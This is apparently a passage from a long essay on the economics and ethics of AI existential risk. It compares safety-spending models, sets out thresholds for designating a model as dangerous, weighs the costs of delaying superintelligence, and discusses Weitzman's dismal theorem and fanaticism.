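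These results support Shulman and Thornley's second claim only when safety is fairly cheap. In the baseline, people who ignore the future still remove two-thirds of the risk that an unlimited budget could remove. If spending a year's GDP would remove only a fifth of the removable risk, they remove 15% of the removable risk, and in a third of the simulations they remove none.

The results also make it less clear that cost-benefit policy is democratically acceptable. Shulman and Thornley's programme costs about $40 billion a year, or roughly 0.14% of American GDP, and Jones's baseline estimate is more than a hundred times as large. A government that funded every measure that passed a cost-benefit test might have to ask voters to spend four times the pandemic's economic loss every year for a decade. Voters could find that as hard to accept as some longtermist policies.

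### Doubts about the inputs

Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, whose median estimate of existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. In *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, a set of slides on Jones's paper, Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, lists biases that could affect such answers, including overconfidence and the framing of the questions. Lashkari also quotes critics who think the survey's organisers framed it from the viewpoint of people already worried about extinction. Shulman and Thornley acknowledge that in an earlier survey, small changes in wording had an implausibly large effect on researchers' answers.

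Jones's 1% risk is well below the survey's medians, and even a 0.5% risk would justify spending 8.3% of GDP in his model. But optimal spending in the model falls to zero at a 0.1% risk, and survey answers that vary with the wording aren't reliable enough to distinguish 1% from 0.1%.

Shulman and Thornley have a better reply for pandemics, one that needs no estimate of the chance that everyone dies. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have occurred about once a century. Cutting the yearly chance of another from 1% to 0.8% would therefore be worth $32 billion a year, more than the pandemic measures they propose would cost. No similar record exists for AI taking control from humans, so this reply doesn't apply to the part of the risk that Ord considers largest.

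Lashkari also asks whether people should plan for the worst plausible probability when they don't trust any single estimate. Doing so favours more spending if the doubt is about how dangerous AI is, but less if the doubt is about whether spending works, because the worst case is then that it achieves nothing.

Nobody has measured how much extinction risk a dollar of spending removes. Jones assumes that spending a year's GDP would eliminate somewhere from 0% to 99% of the removable risk, with every share in that range equally likely, so in half of his simulations the share is about 50% or more. Lashkari puts question marks next to the more modest ε of 0.01. He also doubts that safety spending is separable from AI development, since most proposals for reducing the risk would affect how companies build AI.

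Some spending might increase the danger. A commenter on the forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (a factor of more than 1,000) points out that many people who try to reduce AI risk accuse others in the field of making it worse. Jones's simulations don't include this possibility. On the other hand, his model may be too pessimistic in the cases where the best spending level comes out as zero, because governments can start with the few measures that work best. Shulman and Thornley list and price particular measures, which is more useful here, although they still had to guess the combined effect.

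Economists estimate the value of a statistical life from small risks to individuals, such as the extra danger of a job, and it may not apply to a large risk that everyone shares. Nobody with an income of $85,000 can spend $100,000 on safety in a year. Jones's model allows for this because each further dollar people give up is a greater loss to them as their consumption falls. A rough approximation that ignores this effect, and some of the diminishing returns to safety spending, gives spending of 40% of GDP instead of 15.8%.

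Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, a published comment on Jones, questions whether society values avoiding extinction as much as avoiding the same number of separate deaths. She looks at US spending on asteroid protection. By her rough estimate, the US programme has halved a yearly risk of about 2.4 in a million that an asteroid devastates the country, which saves about 4,000 American lives in expectation over ten years. She puts the cost at $3 billion, or around $750,000 per life. Jones uses $7.5 million per life, ten times as much.

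One explanation is that people really think extinction is less bad than the sum of the deaths. But in a 2023 survey, 60% of American adults wanted NASA to give asteroid defence the highest priority, which seems inconsistent with placing a low value on preventing extinction. Chevalier also suggests that the public has trouble judging very small risks. Countries can also leave the spending to others, because deflecting an asteroid protects everyone.

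Her comparison is good evidence that governments won't spend what Jones recommends, but weaker evidence that he values lives too highly. Most of the reasons philosophers give for treating extinction as different from the sum of the deaths it involves, such as the loss of future generations or of human culture, imply that it is worse.

### From safety budgets to thresholds

These studies estimate the monetary value of reducing risk, whereas a developer has to decide whether a particular model needs safeguards. When K is zero, M is also a reduction in risk multiplied by the value of present lives, so the two questions share that calculation.

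If a miss carried all of the removable risk in Jones's baseline, which is 0.5%, M would be 0.005 and p\* would be about 0.02%, with no weight on future people. A single missed capability is unlikely to carry that much of the risk. If it carried a hundredth as much, q would be 0.00005 and p\* would be about 2%, which is lower than the 3.6% that follows from Nordhaus's ρ with the original q.

The threshold also depends on whose present lives count. Suppose a government counts only 330 million Americans, but the American economy bears the whole cost of a false alarm. In the running example, M is then less than half of F, and p\* rises from 9.1% to about 71%. The temptation to leave safety to other countries can therefore raise thresholds as well as reduce safety spending. Competition between developers also raises p\*. If another company would soon release an equally dangerous model without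 safeguards, designation prevents less harm, which lowers q.

Jones, and Shulman and Thornley, show that present lives are enough to justify much more spending on safety, but K still strongly affects where a threshold lies. Raising K from 0 to 2 triples M and lowers p\* from 9.1% to 3.2%. The same change less than doubles spending in Jones's baseline, because each extra dollar removes less risk than the last and reduces people's wellbeing more. Designation in the running example, by contrast, is a single package with a fixed cost, so tripling M cuts p\* to nearly a third whenever M is already much larger than F.

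Jones's model better fits a developer who can choose between weaker and stronger safeguards. A cheap filter on dangerous questions may be worth having even if K is zero. A larger K would then mainly justify adding more expensive safeguards, each of which removes part of the risk that remains after filtering.

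## What a false alarm costs on the same assumptions

In the running example so far, a false alarm does as much harm as 8,000 deaths, whatever one believes about the future. That may be about right if the false alarm only leads to refused questions and extra security, but it can also delay a technology. If advanced AI would cure diseases or make people much richer, a delay harms everyone who dies or stays poor in the meantime. The size of that harm depends on many of the assumptions that determine M.

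The philosopher Nick Bostrom has assessed the harm of delay from two opposite starting points. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he considered how many happy lives humanity could support if it spread through the universe. Each year of delay means that a vast number of those lives are never lived. But such a future could last billions of years, so even a long delay wastes only a tiny part of it, while extinction wastes all of it. He calculated that cutting the risk of an existential catastrophe by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than 10 million years. On this view, a large K raises M enormously and barely changes F.

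In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) counts only people who already exist. About 170,000 of them die every day, and an AI far more capable than any human might be able to prevent most of those deaths. He therefore compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and rejects the usual comparison with Russian roulette.

### Bostrom's case for launching soon

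His simplest model has two options, which are to launch superintelligence now or never. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, he assumes that medicine could keep everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

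that is, when x is below about 97%. If the technology added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%.

In reality people can also launch later, after more safety research. Let P be the chance that a launch today would kill everyone, and r the yearly rate at which research reduces it. Bostrom sets the death rate before launch at 2.5% a year, and the rate afterwards at 1 in 1,400, or about 0.07%. His formula for the best launch date amounts to waiting as long as

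r × P > 2.5% × (1 − P) − 0.07%.

The left side is the extinction risk that another year of research removes. The right side is the share of people who would die during that year but whom a successful launch would have saved. The small subtraction accounts for the year of waiting itself, which people also live through and which is worth 1/1,400 of the life they hope for.

When P is 20%, research that removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year lowers the risk by about 2.1 points. The loss from waiting is about 1.9 points, so a short wait is worthwhile. The table shows the best wait at this rate of progress as Bostrom adds assumptions. Each row keeps the assumptions from the rows above it.

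| Assumptions | 5% risk today | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only years of life count | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Discount later years at 3% | none | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Life after launch is twice as good | none | none | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Extra years have diminishing value | none | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

Discounting lengthens the wait in the second row because it gives less weight to the distant future, where most of the 1,400 years lie, than to the near years that people risk losing. If life after launch would be far better, discounting shortens the wait, since impatient people want the improvement soon. The last row reflects evidence that people value an extra decade less when they already expect a long life. Even with this caution, someone who starts from a risk of 50% or 80% should launch once the risk has fallen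 to about 21%.

Safety progress might also be uneven, and Bostrom expects it to be fastest just after researchers have a finished system to study. In one scenario, the system is five years away, and safety work removes 5% of the risk a year until then. Once the system exists, the work removes risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first few months, 25% for the following year, and 5% or less after that. The best pause before launch is then about nine months if the risk starts at 20%, and 1.3 years if it starts at 50%. If developers can also choose how soon the system arrives, they should often build it sooner and then pause, a strategy he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

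He also adds safety tests, which a system fails with a probability equal to its true risk. In the same scenario, if developers don't know the risk at first, tests lengthen the average wait from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lower the average risk at launch from 20.2% to 17.3%. In another scenario, tests shorten the average wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years but slightly raise the risk. Tests help in both cases because developers can launch a system early if it keeps passing and hold it back if it fails.

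These results depend heavily on the assumed death rate. A constant 2.5% a year gives the right average of 40 years left, but it greatly overstates deaths in the first few years, because the world's population is young. About 170,000 people die each day, which is about 0.75% of the population each year. If only years of life count, using 0.75% raises the best wait at a 20% risk from eight months to about 11 years. That is somewhat too long, since people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age, but even a death rate of 1% gives nearly nine years.

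Other medical advances would also make waiting less harmful. In the five-year scenario with a risk of 80%, the best pause is 2.2 years. If other treatments had already cut the death rate to 1 in 1,400 by the time the system became available, the best pause would be 7.4 years. Bostrom models this possibility but doesn't estimate how likely it is, so his main results assume that people have no other route to much longer lives.

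### Limits and replies

Bostrom writes that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. Nobody controls the date of superintelligence, and attempts to delay it could backfire. Work might move to less careful developers or to the military. Computing power could keep growing during a pause, making later progress faster and more dangerous. A temporary pause could also turn into a permanent ban.

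He warns that if a pause comes too early, people may decide that it was pointless and refuse to pause later, when it would help. Similarly, if a developer designates harmless models too often, nobody could end up taking its next designation seriously. The running example leaves this loss of credibility out of F.

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström objects to Bostrom's choice of question. Bostrom's earlier work helped to found longtermism, and Häggström thinks Bostrom can't avoid responsibility for his new conclusions by pointing out that they follow from a restricted view. Häggström also thinks the models measure the wrong thing, because people care about more than their own wellbeing. He doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse for a chance to live to 1,000.

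Häggström also objects that Bostrom says nothing about consent. Häggström wants a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone takes such a risk. This requirement concerns who may decide, so it could rule out a launch even if Bostrom's numbers were correct. Its implications for delay are less clear, because people who die waiting for a cure may not have agreed to wait. Häggström could reply that failing to provide a cure is different from exposing someone to a new danger.

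Bostrom also posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on LessWrong, a forum where many people who work on AI safety write. One commenter objected that the calculation ignores existing people's wishes for their children to have happy lives and for the world not to end. Bostrom replied that his paper does discuss concern for children, and that concern for parents pushes the other way. He agreed that a wish for the world to continue needs a separate analysis. He also said he would not argue that the person-affecting stance is correct, but that it may be one part of a more plausible view.

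Another commenter argued that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled everything on a slim chance of immortality. That overstates the case a little, because a gamble needs about a 3% chance of success in Bostrom's simple model. But if people in 1900 had been offered a 10% chance of very long lives and a 90% chance of extinction, the model would have favoured accepting, and it would not have counted the absence of everyone born since as a loss.

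A third commenter defended the focus on living people on the grounds that birth rates are falling and political debate is mostly about people now alive. They also cited the experiments by Schubert and colleagues, in which most participants did not find extinction uniquely bad when asked without prompting. Others replied that people can care less about future generations than about themselves and still care a good deal.

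Even moderate concern for the future changes Bostrom's first result. Suppose future people's lives are worth K whether or not this generation launches, because a later generation could launch instead. Present lives are worth 1 without superintelligence and 35 with it, since 1,400 years is 35 times 40. Launching now is then better if

(1 − x) × (35 + K) > 1 + K,

which means that x must be below 34/(35 + K). The highest acceptable risk falls from 97% at a K of zero to 57% at a K of 25, and to 0.14% at a K of 25,000.

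### How much risk growth is worth

Longer life is only one possible benefit of AI. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, a draft of a 2024 article, Jones (2023) asks how much extinction risk people should accept for faster economic growth. His later work on safety budgets addresses a different question, which does not involve the benefits of AI.

In Jones's first model, each year of using a powerful AI makes people 10% richer but carries a 1% chance of ending the world. They should keep using it until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because 10% divided by 1% is ten. Jones values a year of life in America today at about $250,000, which is about six times annual consumption of about $40,000, and this multiple rises as people get richer.

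How quickly the multiple rises depends on η, which measures how fast the gain from an extra dollar falls as people get richer. If η is 1, the multiple reaches ten only when people are 55 times richer, so they should use the AI for 40 years and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If η is 2, they should stop after 4.5 years, when they are 57% richer and have taken a 4% risk of extinction. If the yearly risk of extinction is 2% instead of 1%, the target multiple is five, which Americans have already passed, so they should not use the AI at all.

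The difference is large because wellbeing has a ceiling when η is above 1. With an η of 2 and Jones's figures, even infinite wealth would make a year of life only one-sixth better. When η is 1 or less, there is no ceiling, so infinite wealth is worth any risk short of certain extinction, a conclusion Jones finds unappealing.

In his second model, the danger comes only once, when people adopt the AI. Without AI, incomes grow by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The table gives the highest risk of extinction worth accepting.

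| η | 10% growth | Infinite wealth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite wealth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

If AI only makes people richer, raising η from about 1 to 2 cuts the acceptable risk from 35% to 4.9%. If it also halves the death rate, so that people live for 200 years instead of 100, the acceptable risk is over 25% at every η in the table. The ceiling on wellbeing from consumption doesn't limit the benefit of longer lives. Jones writes that lower mortality and extinction risk are "in the same units".

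In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), Growiec and Prettner compare AI scenarios ranging from extinction to abundance. They conclude that even an unlikely catastrophe can justify large investments in safety, and that in some cases people would prefer that nobody develop the technology. Jones reaches similar conclusions for an η of 2 or 3, as long as AI doesn't lengthen lives.

In Jones's model, giving more weight to future generations can lower or raise the acceptable risk, depending on the benefits. When he lowers the discount rate almost to zero, the acceptable risk for infinite wealth alone falls from 7.1% to 3.1% at an η of 2, because more is at stake. If the benefits also include a halved death rate, the acceptable risk rises from 30% to 91%, because later generations would live longer too. The population would also grow faster, since he holds the birth rate constant.

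In another of Jones's examples, the population doesn't keep growing. One million people are born each year, and the world lasts 10,000 years. Halving the death rate doubles the number of people alive at any time from 100 million to 200 million, so someone who counts every life equally should accept a risk of nearly 50%.

These limits apply to a choice between using the AI now and never using it, whereas a false alarm only postpones its use. If the million people born each year get their longer lives a year late, the world loses one of 10,000 years of the benefit, so the large numbers in Jones's calculation don't make delay correspondingly harmful. Bostrom's figure of 10 million years rests on the same reasoning.

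The ceiling on wellbeing also limits the loss from delaying wealth. With an η of 2, a year without infinite wealth is at most as bad for each living person as losing one-sixth of a year of life, or about 0.4% of the 40 years they have left. That is about half the annual loss from deaths. With an η of 1, the loss from delay would have no limit.

Jones and Bostrom both treat a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of people. Jones notes that many people feel these are not equally bad, which could justify lower limits on acceptable risk, as a K above zero does.

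### When a year's delay pays for itself

About 0.75% of people die each year. If a delayed system would have ended those deaths, a year's delay deprives 0.75% of people of the long lives they would have had, while extinction deprives everyone of theirs. If only present people count, the delay has to cut the risk of extinction by about 0.75 percentage points to do as much good as harm.

With future people included, the required cut is 0.75 points divided by 1 + K, because extinction destroys their lives too but a short delay does not. That is about 0.03 points when K is 25 and 0.00003 points when K is 25,000.

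In the running example, suppose a false alarm has a 1% chance of causing such a delay, and the delay does nothing for safety. The expected cost of the delay is 0.01 × 0.0075 = 0.000075, as bad as 600,000 deaths. This is 75 times the original cost of a false alarm, so the original cost can now be ignored. The last column of the table assumes that designating a truly dangerous model causes the same delay, so the cost of delay is subtracted from M.

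| K | p\* with the original F | p\* with delay from false alarms | p\* if every designation risks delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.1% | 88% | never designate |
| 25 | 0.38% | 22% | 29% |
| 25,000 | 0.0004% | 0.03% | 0.03% |

A developer who counts only present people should now tolerate a model that is very likely to be dangerous. In the last column, they should not designate the model even if they are certain it is dangerous, because the safeguards would cause 600,000 expected deaths and prevent only 80,000. Subtracting the burden of safeguards from M made almost no difference in the original example, but here it rules out designation for anyone whose K is below 6.5.

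Nobody has measured the 1% chance, and the result is very sensitive to it. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, p\* at K = 0 is about 15%. If the chance stays at 1% but the loss is a month instead of a year, p\* at K = 0 is about 42%.

There are good reasons to think the chance is small for most designations. OpenAI designated ChatGPT agent and released it anyway, with filters that block some biology questions. Holding a model back is a bigger step, but one developer's decision to do so doesn't stop its competitors. Bostrom describes the leading developer as a small number of months ahead, which limits how long its caution can delay everyone else. A rule that binds all developers could cause a much longer delay.

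The delayed system would also have to be the one that ends most deaths. A model that helps biologists work somewhat faster might bring some cures forward by weeks. If delaying that model by a year leads to a hundredth of the deaths assumed here, and the chance of delay is still 1%, F is only 0.00000175 and p\* is again about 15% when K is zero.

Very long lives could also lower K. K is 25 if the background extinction risk is 0.1% a year and 2.5% of people die and are replaced each year. If people lived for 1,400 years and births fell to match deaths, people alive today would make up a much larger share of the future population. K would drop to about 0.7, and p\* would rise from 22% to 81%. If the number of births each year stayed the same, K would stay at 25, but the population would eventually become 35 times as large.

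The same break-even calculation applies to deliberate slowdowns. Häggström worried that Bostrom's paper would encourage Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, to press ahead. In September 2026, Amodei instead called for a slowdown to gain "an extra year or two". If only people alive now count, and the delayed systems would have ended most deaths as soon as they arrived, the slowdown would have to cut extinction risk by 0.75 to 1.5 percentage points to break even.

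If the chance of existential catastrophe from AI is 10%, as Toby Ord estimates, a one-year slowdown would need to remove 7.5% of that risk to be justified, and a two-year slowdown 15%. That seems possible if developers use the time well. If the chance is only 1%, a one-year slowdown would need to remove three-quarters of the risk, and a two-year slowdown would not be justified even if it removed all of it. At a K of 25, a cut of 0.03 to 0.06 percentage points would be enough under either estimate. Bostrom's models often support a pause of about this length if it comes once the system exists and researchers can study it.

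### When delay is itself dangerous

The calculation so far assumes that waiting adds nothing to the risk of extinction. That may be wrong if humanity is in a time of perils that advanced technology would end. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2026) argue that growth can shorten the dangerous period. Their work builds on a 2020 model in which, as Bostrom summarises it, faster growth can improve humanity's long-run chances even if it raises the risk at first.

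Suppose the background extinction risk is 0.2% a year and a delayed system would have reduced it almost to zero. A false alarm with a 1% chance of causing a year's delay then adds 0.01 × 0.002 = 0.00002 to the chance of extinction. The loss is 0.00002 × (1 + K), on top of the deaths from disease and old age.

The loss from a miss is 0.00001 × (1 + K). The losses from a miss and a false alarm now both include future people, so when K is large, K cancels out and p\* approaches 0.00002 / (0.00002 + 0.00001), or 67%. At a K of 1,800, the earlier figure for a time of perils that lasts 200 years, p\* would be only 0.4% if the only loss from delay were present lives. A developer who cares a great deal about the future could therefore have nearly as high a threshold as one who ignores it.

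Designation is then a choice between two extinction risks, and better estimates of K don't help. The choice depends on whether the system would end the danger. If it has only a one-in-ten chance of doing so, p\* at a K of 1,800 falls to 17%. Thorstad's objections to the time of perils apply here too, and advanced AI may itself be one of the dangers. If a year's delay let researchers cut the risk from AI by more than 0.2 percentage points, extinction would be less likely overall, and for someone with a large K the false alarm would do more good than harm.

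### Waiting for better evidence

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) study new technologies with both large benefits and large harms. Jones summarises an earlier version of their result as showing that delaying adoption can be best if the harms are partly irreversible. By waiting, people may learn more before they do something they can't undo. They can still adopt the technology later, but they can't bring back those who died in the meantime.

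This favours a third option besides designation and release, which is to hold the model back for testing. Take the running example, with a K of 25 and a false alarm as bad as 600,000 deaths. If the developer thinks the model is 10% likely to have the dangerous ability, release is better than designation, because its expected harm is equal to 208,000 deaths rather than 540,000. Suppose, though, that a month of tests would settle the question, and that the delay would do a twelfth as much harm as a full false alarm, equal to 50,000 deaths. Testing is then better than either, and it remains the best option whenever that probability is between about 2.4% and 92%.

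A month of tests may well not settle the question, since the eight-week laboratory trial of novices did not. If the tests have only a 50% chance of giving a clear answer, and the developer releases the model when they don't, expected deaths are about 154,000, which is still fewer than with immediate release. If the chance of a clear answer is below about 24%, the developer should release the model without waiting.

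## When unbounded future stakes decide the threshold

The future-to-present ratio K has no natural upper limit. It is 1.7 with Nordhaus's rate of impatience and about a million with Bostrom's estimate of future lives. It is infinite for someone whose rate of impatience is zero and who thinks humanity has any chance of lasting forever.

In the running example, p\* = 1/(11 + 10K), which approaches zero as K grows. If a model has the dangerous ability with probability p, designation has the lower expected cost once 1 + K exceeds (1 − p)/(10p). A one-in-a-million probability is therefore enough to justify designation when K is above about 100,000. With an infinite K, a developer has to designate even a model that can barely write a sentence, unless someone can prove it harmless.

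Test results stop mattering long before that. Suppose a developer thinks a model is 10% likely to have the ability, and that the tests would miss it in one of every 1,000 models that have it, because of a bad prompt or a laboratory mistake. If the tests find no sign of the ability, the probability that the model has it is still 1 in 9,001. If K is above about 900, p\* is below 1 in 9,001, so no test result could persuade the developer not to designate.

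All this assumes that a false alarm never contributes to extinction. The delay in the last section had a 0.00002 probability of doing so, which kept p\* near 67% for someone with a very large K. If that probability is a, p\* approaches a/(a + q) instead of zero as K grows. If a is one in a billion, the limit is 0.01%. For very large K, the threshold therefore depends on the ratio of a to q, two tiny probabilities that nobody has measured.

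If K is actually infinite, p\* is undefined, because F and M are both infinite and infinity divided by infinity has no value. The developer could choose whichever option makes extinction less likely, which again gives a threshold of a/(a + q). But this rule ignores every loss to people now alive short of extinction.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Economists met a similar problem in climate policy. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) proved a "dismal theorem", which says that under some common assumptions, people should be willing to pay almost anything to reduce the risk of catastrophe.

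He sets consumption per person today at 1 and calls future consumption C. One more unit of consumption in the future adds wellbeing in proportion to C^−η, where η is the same measure as in the Ramsey rule. If η is 2, the extra unit does 100 times as much good when consumption has fallen to a tenth of today's level, and 10,000 times as much at a hundredth. What people should give up now to guarantee that unit depends on the average of C^−η over everything that might happen. The theorem shows that this average can be infinite:

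1. Write C as exp(Y), so that a very negative Y is a catastrophe. The extra unit then does good in proportion to exp(−ηY), which grows exponentially as Y falls.
2. If Y follows a normal bell curve and its spread is known, the probability of a very negative Y shrinks even faster than exp(−ηY) grows. The average is finite.
3. In practice nobody knows the spread. People estimate it from a limited number of observations, and it might be much larger than these suggest. Averaging over the possible spreads gives a curve with a "fat tail", in which the probability of extreme outcomes shrinks only as a power of Y.
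4. An exponential eventually outgrows any power, so the average is infinite. More observations make the tail thinner, but no finite number makes it thin enough.

Weitzman listed "runaway computer systems" among half a dozen risks that might be comparable to climate change, although he thought climate change more worrying. He was less concerned about asteroids because astronomers know something about their orbits and how often they have hit the Earth. There is no such record for advanced AI, so on his reasoning the probability distribution of its possible damage should have a fat tail.

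The infinity in the theorem comes from how badly off people might become, while K can become infinite because of how long humanity might last. Either can make M infinite.

### What the critics showed

Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, objected to Weitzman's assumption that utility falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. Suppose a killer asteroid might hit the Earth, and deflecting it would cost $10 trillion. Under this assumption, we should pay even if the probability of impact were 10^−1,000,000. But real societies accept tiny risks of disaster when preventing them would be ruinous.

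Nordhaus also showed that a fat tail alone does not produce the result. In his simplified version, the probability of very low consumption c shrinks in proportion to c^k. Expected utility stays finite as long as risk aversion η is below k + 2, so it diverges only if the tail is very fat or people are very averse to risk.

Nordhaus suggests checking whether a decision stops changing much as one considers increasingly rare events. Planners might keep buildings 100 metres from a fault because of the worst earthquake in a century, and find that the worst in 10,000 years hardly changes that distance. If the distance instead keeps growing to 200, 400 and 1,000 metres as they consider rarer earthquakes, there is no best policy. Nordhaus calls this "strong tail dominance", and he found no convincing example of it.

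Some beliefs about the future would fail his check. Suppose there is a half chance that the future is worth 2 × L, a quarter chance that it is worth 4 × L, an eighth that it is worth 8 × L, and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to K, so the threshold keeps falling toward zero as a developer considers more of them. Considering the first ten gives a K of 10 and a p\* of 0.9%, and considering the first hundred gives a K of 100 and a p\* of 0.1%.

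Nordhaus also objects that the theorem contains no policy choice. If nothing could stop the worst asteroids, they would be irrelevant to any decision about asteroids. Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, thinks this objection fails because the theorem can be extended to policies that only make catastrophe less likely. With the damage function from Nordhaus's climate model and a standard estimate of the tail, expected welfare is infinitely bad for any η above 1.5, unless the policy also makes the tail thinner.

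Millner accepts the objection about utility but shows that it doesn't fully solve the problem. Even if every individual's utility has a lower limit, social welfare may not. Social welfare can depend heavily on the most risk-averse people, however few they are.

Pindyck (2010), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, calculated the effect of limiting how valuable an extra unit of consumption can become. He assumes that warming of T degrees divides consumption by 1 + T, and compares a thin-tailed and a fat-tailed probability distribution for warming. Both give about a 10% chance of at least 4.5°C, but the chance of at least 20°C is about 1 in 22,000 with the thin tail and 1.7% with the fat one. He then supposes that the value of an extra unit stops rising beyond some temperature. The table, calculated from his formulas with an η of 2, gives the average value of that unit, where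 1 is its value without warming.

| Value stops rising at | Thin tail | Fat tail |
|---|---|---|
| 5°C | 10.4 | 7.9 |
| 10°C | 12.6 | 12.8 |
| 20°C | 13.0 | 20.8 |
| 100°C | 13.0 | 63.1 |
| Never | 13.0 | infinite |

Any limit makes the justified spending finite, and with a low limit the thin tail justifies more spending than the fat one. But with the fat tail, the amount depends on the limit, and there is little evidence about where that limit is.

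Weitzman had expected this reply. His model includes a lowest possible level of consumption, which he derives from the value of avoiding the end of civilisation. If that value is 100 times a year's consumption per person, the lowest level is about 1% of today's, and an extra unit of consumption at that level does about 10,000 times as much good as one today. If the value is 1,000 times a year's consumption, an extra unit does about a million times as much good. He concluded that it is easy to remove the infinity symbol but not the dependence on limits that nobody really understands.

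Pindyck suggests that the limit could be a large multiple of the value of a statistical life, to reflect the loss of future generations. In the running example, that multiple is 1 + K. A finite K gives a definite p\*, but when K is large, each tenfold increase in it divides p\* by about ten.

Pindyck also points out that the money to avoid different catastrophes has to come from the same budget. If people would pay 10% of GDP to avoid each of twelve catastrophes considered alone, avoiding all twelve at that price would take 120% of GDP. A developer who tests for biological, cyber and AI research capabilities has the same problem if each seems to justify unlimited spending.

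The Australian Treasury lecture points out that Jones's results also support spending on AI safety, without relying on the dismal theorem.

### Fanaticism

Suppose K is one million. At the threshold, p is 1 in 10 million and q is still 1 in 100,000, so the developer accepts a loss as bad as 8,000 deaths for a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving humanity. Philosophers call it fanaticism to prefer a chance of an enormous gain to a certain large gain, however small the chance.

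It is surprisingly hard to avoid letting enormous but improbable stakes decide. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine that you are dying and have a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9%. He keeps making offers, each for ten times as many years at 99.9% of the previous probability, and you accept because each looks like a good trade. After 50,000 trades you have a ticket for 10^50,000 years with less than one chance in 10^21 of working, and you die that night.

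Beckstead and Thomas conclude that there are only three options. The first is to accept every trade in the series, which they call recklessness and which is nearly the same as fanaticism. The second, which they call timidity, is to refuse some trade even though it makes the prize enormously larger and barely lowers the chance of winning it. The third is to deny that a series of improvements must end in something better than where it began.

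Hayden Wilkinson's *In Defence of Fanaticism* (2022) argues that we should accept fanaticism because the alternatives are worse. People who reject it must sometimes let their choices depend on distant events they can't affect, such as how well people lived in ancient Egypt. They may also have to make judgements they know they would reject if they learned more.

Accepting fanaticism also causes problems. The series of futures above, with a half chance of 2 × L, a quarter chance of 4 × L and so on, has the same form as a puzzle called the St Petersburg gamble. A fanatic values this gamble more than any result it can produce, so they would exchange any result for another try, even though the new gamble is no better than the first.

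Beckstead and Thomas show that, under weak assumptions, fanatics must also prefer any chance of an infinite gain, however small, to a guaranteed finite gain of any size. A fanatical developer who thought humanity had a one in 10^100 chance of lasting forever would have to judge every model by its effect on that chance.

### The price of each escape

The simplest way to avoid fanaticism is to ignore very small probabilities. Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested this in a letter in 1714, and the philosopher Bradley Monton has recently defended it. But any outcome becomes improbable if described in enough detail. A pandemic might have a 1-in-1,000 chance of starting next year, but the chance that it starts on a particular street at a particular minute is far smaller. Someone who ignored each of these detailed outcomes would ignore the pandemic altogether.

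Beckstead and Thomas repair the rule by ignoring only the best and worst extremes of each option, except to break ties. This avoids the problem of description but has the strange implication that creating 10^80 good lives with a probability just below the cut-off would be no better than creating a single life with a probability just above it. The rule also allows long shots above the cut-off, which may be hardly more reasonable than those just below it.

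Another way to keep p\* from falling to zero is to put an upper limit on the value of the future, which gives K a maximum. But if the limit applies to all the value in the universe, a flourishing civilisation in a distant galaxy could bring the total close to it, and humanity's extinction would then matter much less. It is hard to believe that a developer's decision to designate a model should depend on whether such a civilisation exists.

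A limit can also require extreme caution about trivial losses. Beckstead and Thomas compare two bets on a coin. If it lands heads, bet A gives 10^10 years of happy life and bet B gives 10^80. If it lands tails, A gives an hour of misery and B gives an hour and one second. If 10^10 years is already close enough to the limit, A is better because it avoids the extra second of misery.

Giving up transitivity means accepting that A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C. Each trade in the devil's series could then be an improvement without the whole series being one. This would be awkward for setting a threshold, because a developer might prefer strict safeguards to moderate ones, moderate ones to none, and none to strict ones. Any choice would then be worse than one of the others.

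None of these drawbacks seems to me as bad as letting one chance in 10^100 determine policy, but that is a judgement about which absurdity to accept. A practical advantage of limiting the value of the future is that a developer can apply the limit to humanity's future alone and ignore distant galaxies. The developer can then use the limit as a rule for decisions without claiming that it is the true theory of value.

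### Whether the probabilities are really tiny

People who worry about extinction often reply that they don't rely on tiny probabilities. Ord estimates a 10% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI, and *Extinction risk and longtermism* suggests a 5% to 10% chance of long-term survival.

Both probabilities concern what will happen overall, but a developer needs the chance that this designation changes the outcome, which is p × q. The table shows that chance for a model exactly at the threshold.

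| K | p\* | Chance that designation prevents extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.1% | 1 in 1.1 million |
| 25 | 0.38% | 1 in 26 million |
| 25,000 | 0.0004% | 1 in 25 billion |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00001% | 1 in a trillion |

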